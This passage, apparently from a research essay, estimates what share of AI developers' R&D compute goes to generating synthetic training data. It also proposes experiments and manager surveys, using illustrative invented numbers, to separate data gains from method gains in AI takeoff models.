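The shares are uncertain. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 alone, Denain and Wu give a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million, or 4–36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share for final runs to 12.2% (range 6.4–23.5%). That share is probably too low, because total spending still includes research on the video models.

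OpenAI's total comes from press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The reports list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, where the $1 billion is one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes two years, so it counts $2 billion for research. If the period were three years, the share for final runs would be about 8% instead of 9.6%.

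The cost of OpenAI's final runs is also an outside estimate. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give $130 million and the high values nearly $1.2 billion, though neither combination is likely.

The figures don't separate generated data from the experiments and unreleased models in the remainder, so data generation outside the final training runs could have used anywhere from a few per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute to more than half. The shares also measure spending rather than computation performed, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

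### The guess of about 20%

The Transformer article on data bottlenecks mentions guesses that data generation takes around 20% of compute, which would mean billions of dollars at each large company. The text gives no source for these guesses. The figure matches Dean's compute forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, which gives 20% for each year from 2024 to 2026 and 22–27% during 2027.

Dean calls that part of the forecast a best guess, not an informed forecast. For 2024, he supposes that OpenAI used an average of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to generate data. In his illustration, a large unreleased model generates 5 trillion tokens, and OpenAI keeps them all. GPT-4o generates another 500 trillion, and OpenAI keeps about one in sixteen after search and grading. These amounts illustrate what 20% could produce, but they are not evidence that OpenAI used that share.

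The rest of the forecast is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimates. Dean forecast that 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute would go to training runs and 25% to generated data, experiments and research automation combined. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 7% of all compute spending and other R&D about 66%. The two could agree only if much of Dean's training category went to models that OpenAI never released. Either way, there is little reason to trust his figure for generated data to within a factor of two.

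Dean's 20% is also a share of all compute, including what serves customers. If it were right for 2024, data generation would have used about 27% of OpenAI's R&D compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so the same 20% would have been about 40% of R&D compute that year. Using 20% as the share of R&D compute in a model would therefore understate Dean's guess considerably.

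In their measured accounts for Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues attribute 675 of about 4,079 tonnes of operational emissions (17%) to separate data generation. The share is 37% by chip-hours, but the chips that generated the data drew about a third as much power as those used for training, so their hours are not comparable. Neither share includes the traces generated during reinforcement learning, which the accounts list under final runs and development.

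Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours across the project. If it used energy at the same rate as the final post-training of the larger reasoning model, and generation took the same 87% of that energy, all trace generation together caused a little over a quarter of operational emissions. This suggests Dean's guess has the right order of magnitude for one open research project. Morrison and colleagues note that their result for development, 82% of chip-hours, is similar to the shares Denain and Wu found at companies. But the 82% excludes separate data generation, so we can't infer from the similarity how much separate data generation companies do.

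### When a spending share equals an elasticity

An input's share of spending equals its elasticity if the developer has already moved money between inputs until no further shift would help.

An input's share of spending equals its elasticity only if the developer minimises its costs and doubling every input doubles the output, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If output less than doubles, the elasticities add up to less than one while the shares still add up to 100%, so each share overstates its elasticity. If the developer misjudges what each input is worth, the shares will reflect its mistaken beliefs. Such errors are likely when a use of compute is new and growing fast.

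A shortage of chips is less of a problem for comparing uses of compute with each other. The same chip can generate traces or run an experiment, so a sensible developer divides its chips in proportion to the two elasticities even if it can't buy more. Comparing compute with staff is less reliable, because the developer might want to spend more on chips than it can.

The denominator also has to include staff costs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's 2025 expenses of about $9.7 billion consisted of $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. If Anthropic had spent 20% of its total compute budget on generating data, that would have been 33% of R&D compute spending, but 19% of R&D compute, staff and other costs combined. Not all of those other costs are for research, so the right share is between the two.

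A developer may also pay for traces this year and use them to train several models, as DeepSeek did within one project. Part of this year's spending is then an investment in later models, so the year's total can exceed what the elasticity for the current model would justify.

Even a perfectly measured share would reflect only η, the gain from more generation compute, and not θ, on which the data loop depends.

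### Measurements that would separate the two

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could publish without revealing much. They think the biggest unknowns are how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, how R&D spending is divided between inputs, and how much models contribute to research. They suggest that outsiders could partially estimate spending on training data by looking at contractors such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Those estimates would miss the traces that developers generate on their own chips.

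Published totals for generation compute would help with the spending question but probably not with the loop. If generation compute triples and capability rises by 16 points every year, a modeler can explain the same improvement in data with a high η, a high θ or any mixture of the two. Experiments can vary generation compute and capability separately.

A developer could find out how much of A comes from data by training models with old and new methods on old and new data. The numbers below are invented to match the earlier example, and show the reduction in training compute needed to reach the same capability.

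| | Last year's data | This year's data |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's methods | 1× | 1.44× |
| This year's methods | 2.1× | 3× |

Here the two savings multiply to give the total, so the modeler can use 2.1 as the growth in A excluding data. If the combined saving were fourfold, some of the new methods would work only with the new data, and there would be no single correct way to divide the saving between methods and data. To separate the effect of the generated traces from other improvements in data, the developer would need another dataset that leaves the traces out. It should also repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because some methods help large models more.

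The earlier test for θd, which trains identical students on traces from two generators, measures the loop directly. Both generators must get the same number of operations, counting failed attempts and checks. Repeating the test with a larger budget for both also shows the effect of compute. The scores are again invented.

| Generator | Student's score with 10²² operations of generation | Student's score with 10²³ |
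|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 120 | 122 |
| This year's model, 10 points better | 121 | 123 |

The better generator raises the student's score by one point at either budget, so θd is about 0.1. Ten times more compute raises the score by two points. In this example, developers would get most of their improvement in data from an input that takeoff models already contain. If the scores were 120 and 120.5 in the top row and 124 and 124.5 in the bottom row, θd would be 0.4 and the loop would warrant its own term.

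The generators should be successive models, each trained partly on its predecessor's traces. Song and colleagues found that the gains from filtering shrink with repeated self-training, so comparing small models with large ones could overstate the loop's effect.

If the test uses a fixed set of problems, it may understate the loop, because a better generator could soon have nothing left to add. Letting each generator write its own problems avoids this, as long as human experts spend the same number of hours on every dataset. Running the test both ways would show how much of the loop depends on new problems.

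A cheaper option would be to survey research managers. To find out whether labour can replace experiment compute, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the labour, and how much with twice the experiment compute. A similar survey could ask how much the next model would improve with twice the generation compute, and how much with a better generator on the same chips. The managers would be guessing, but they would at least know how their own data pipelines perform.
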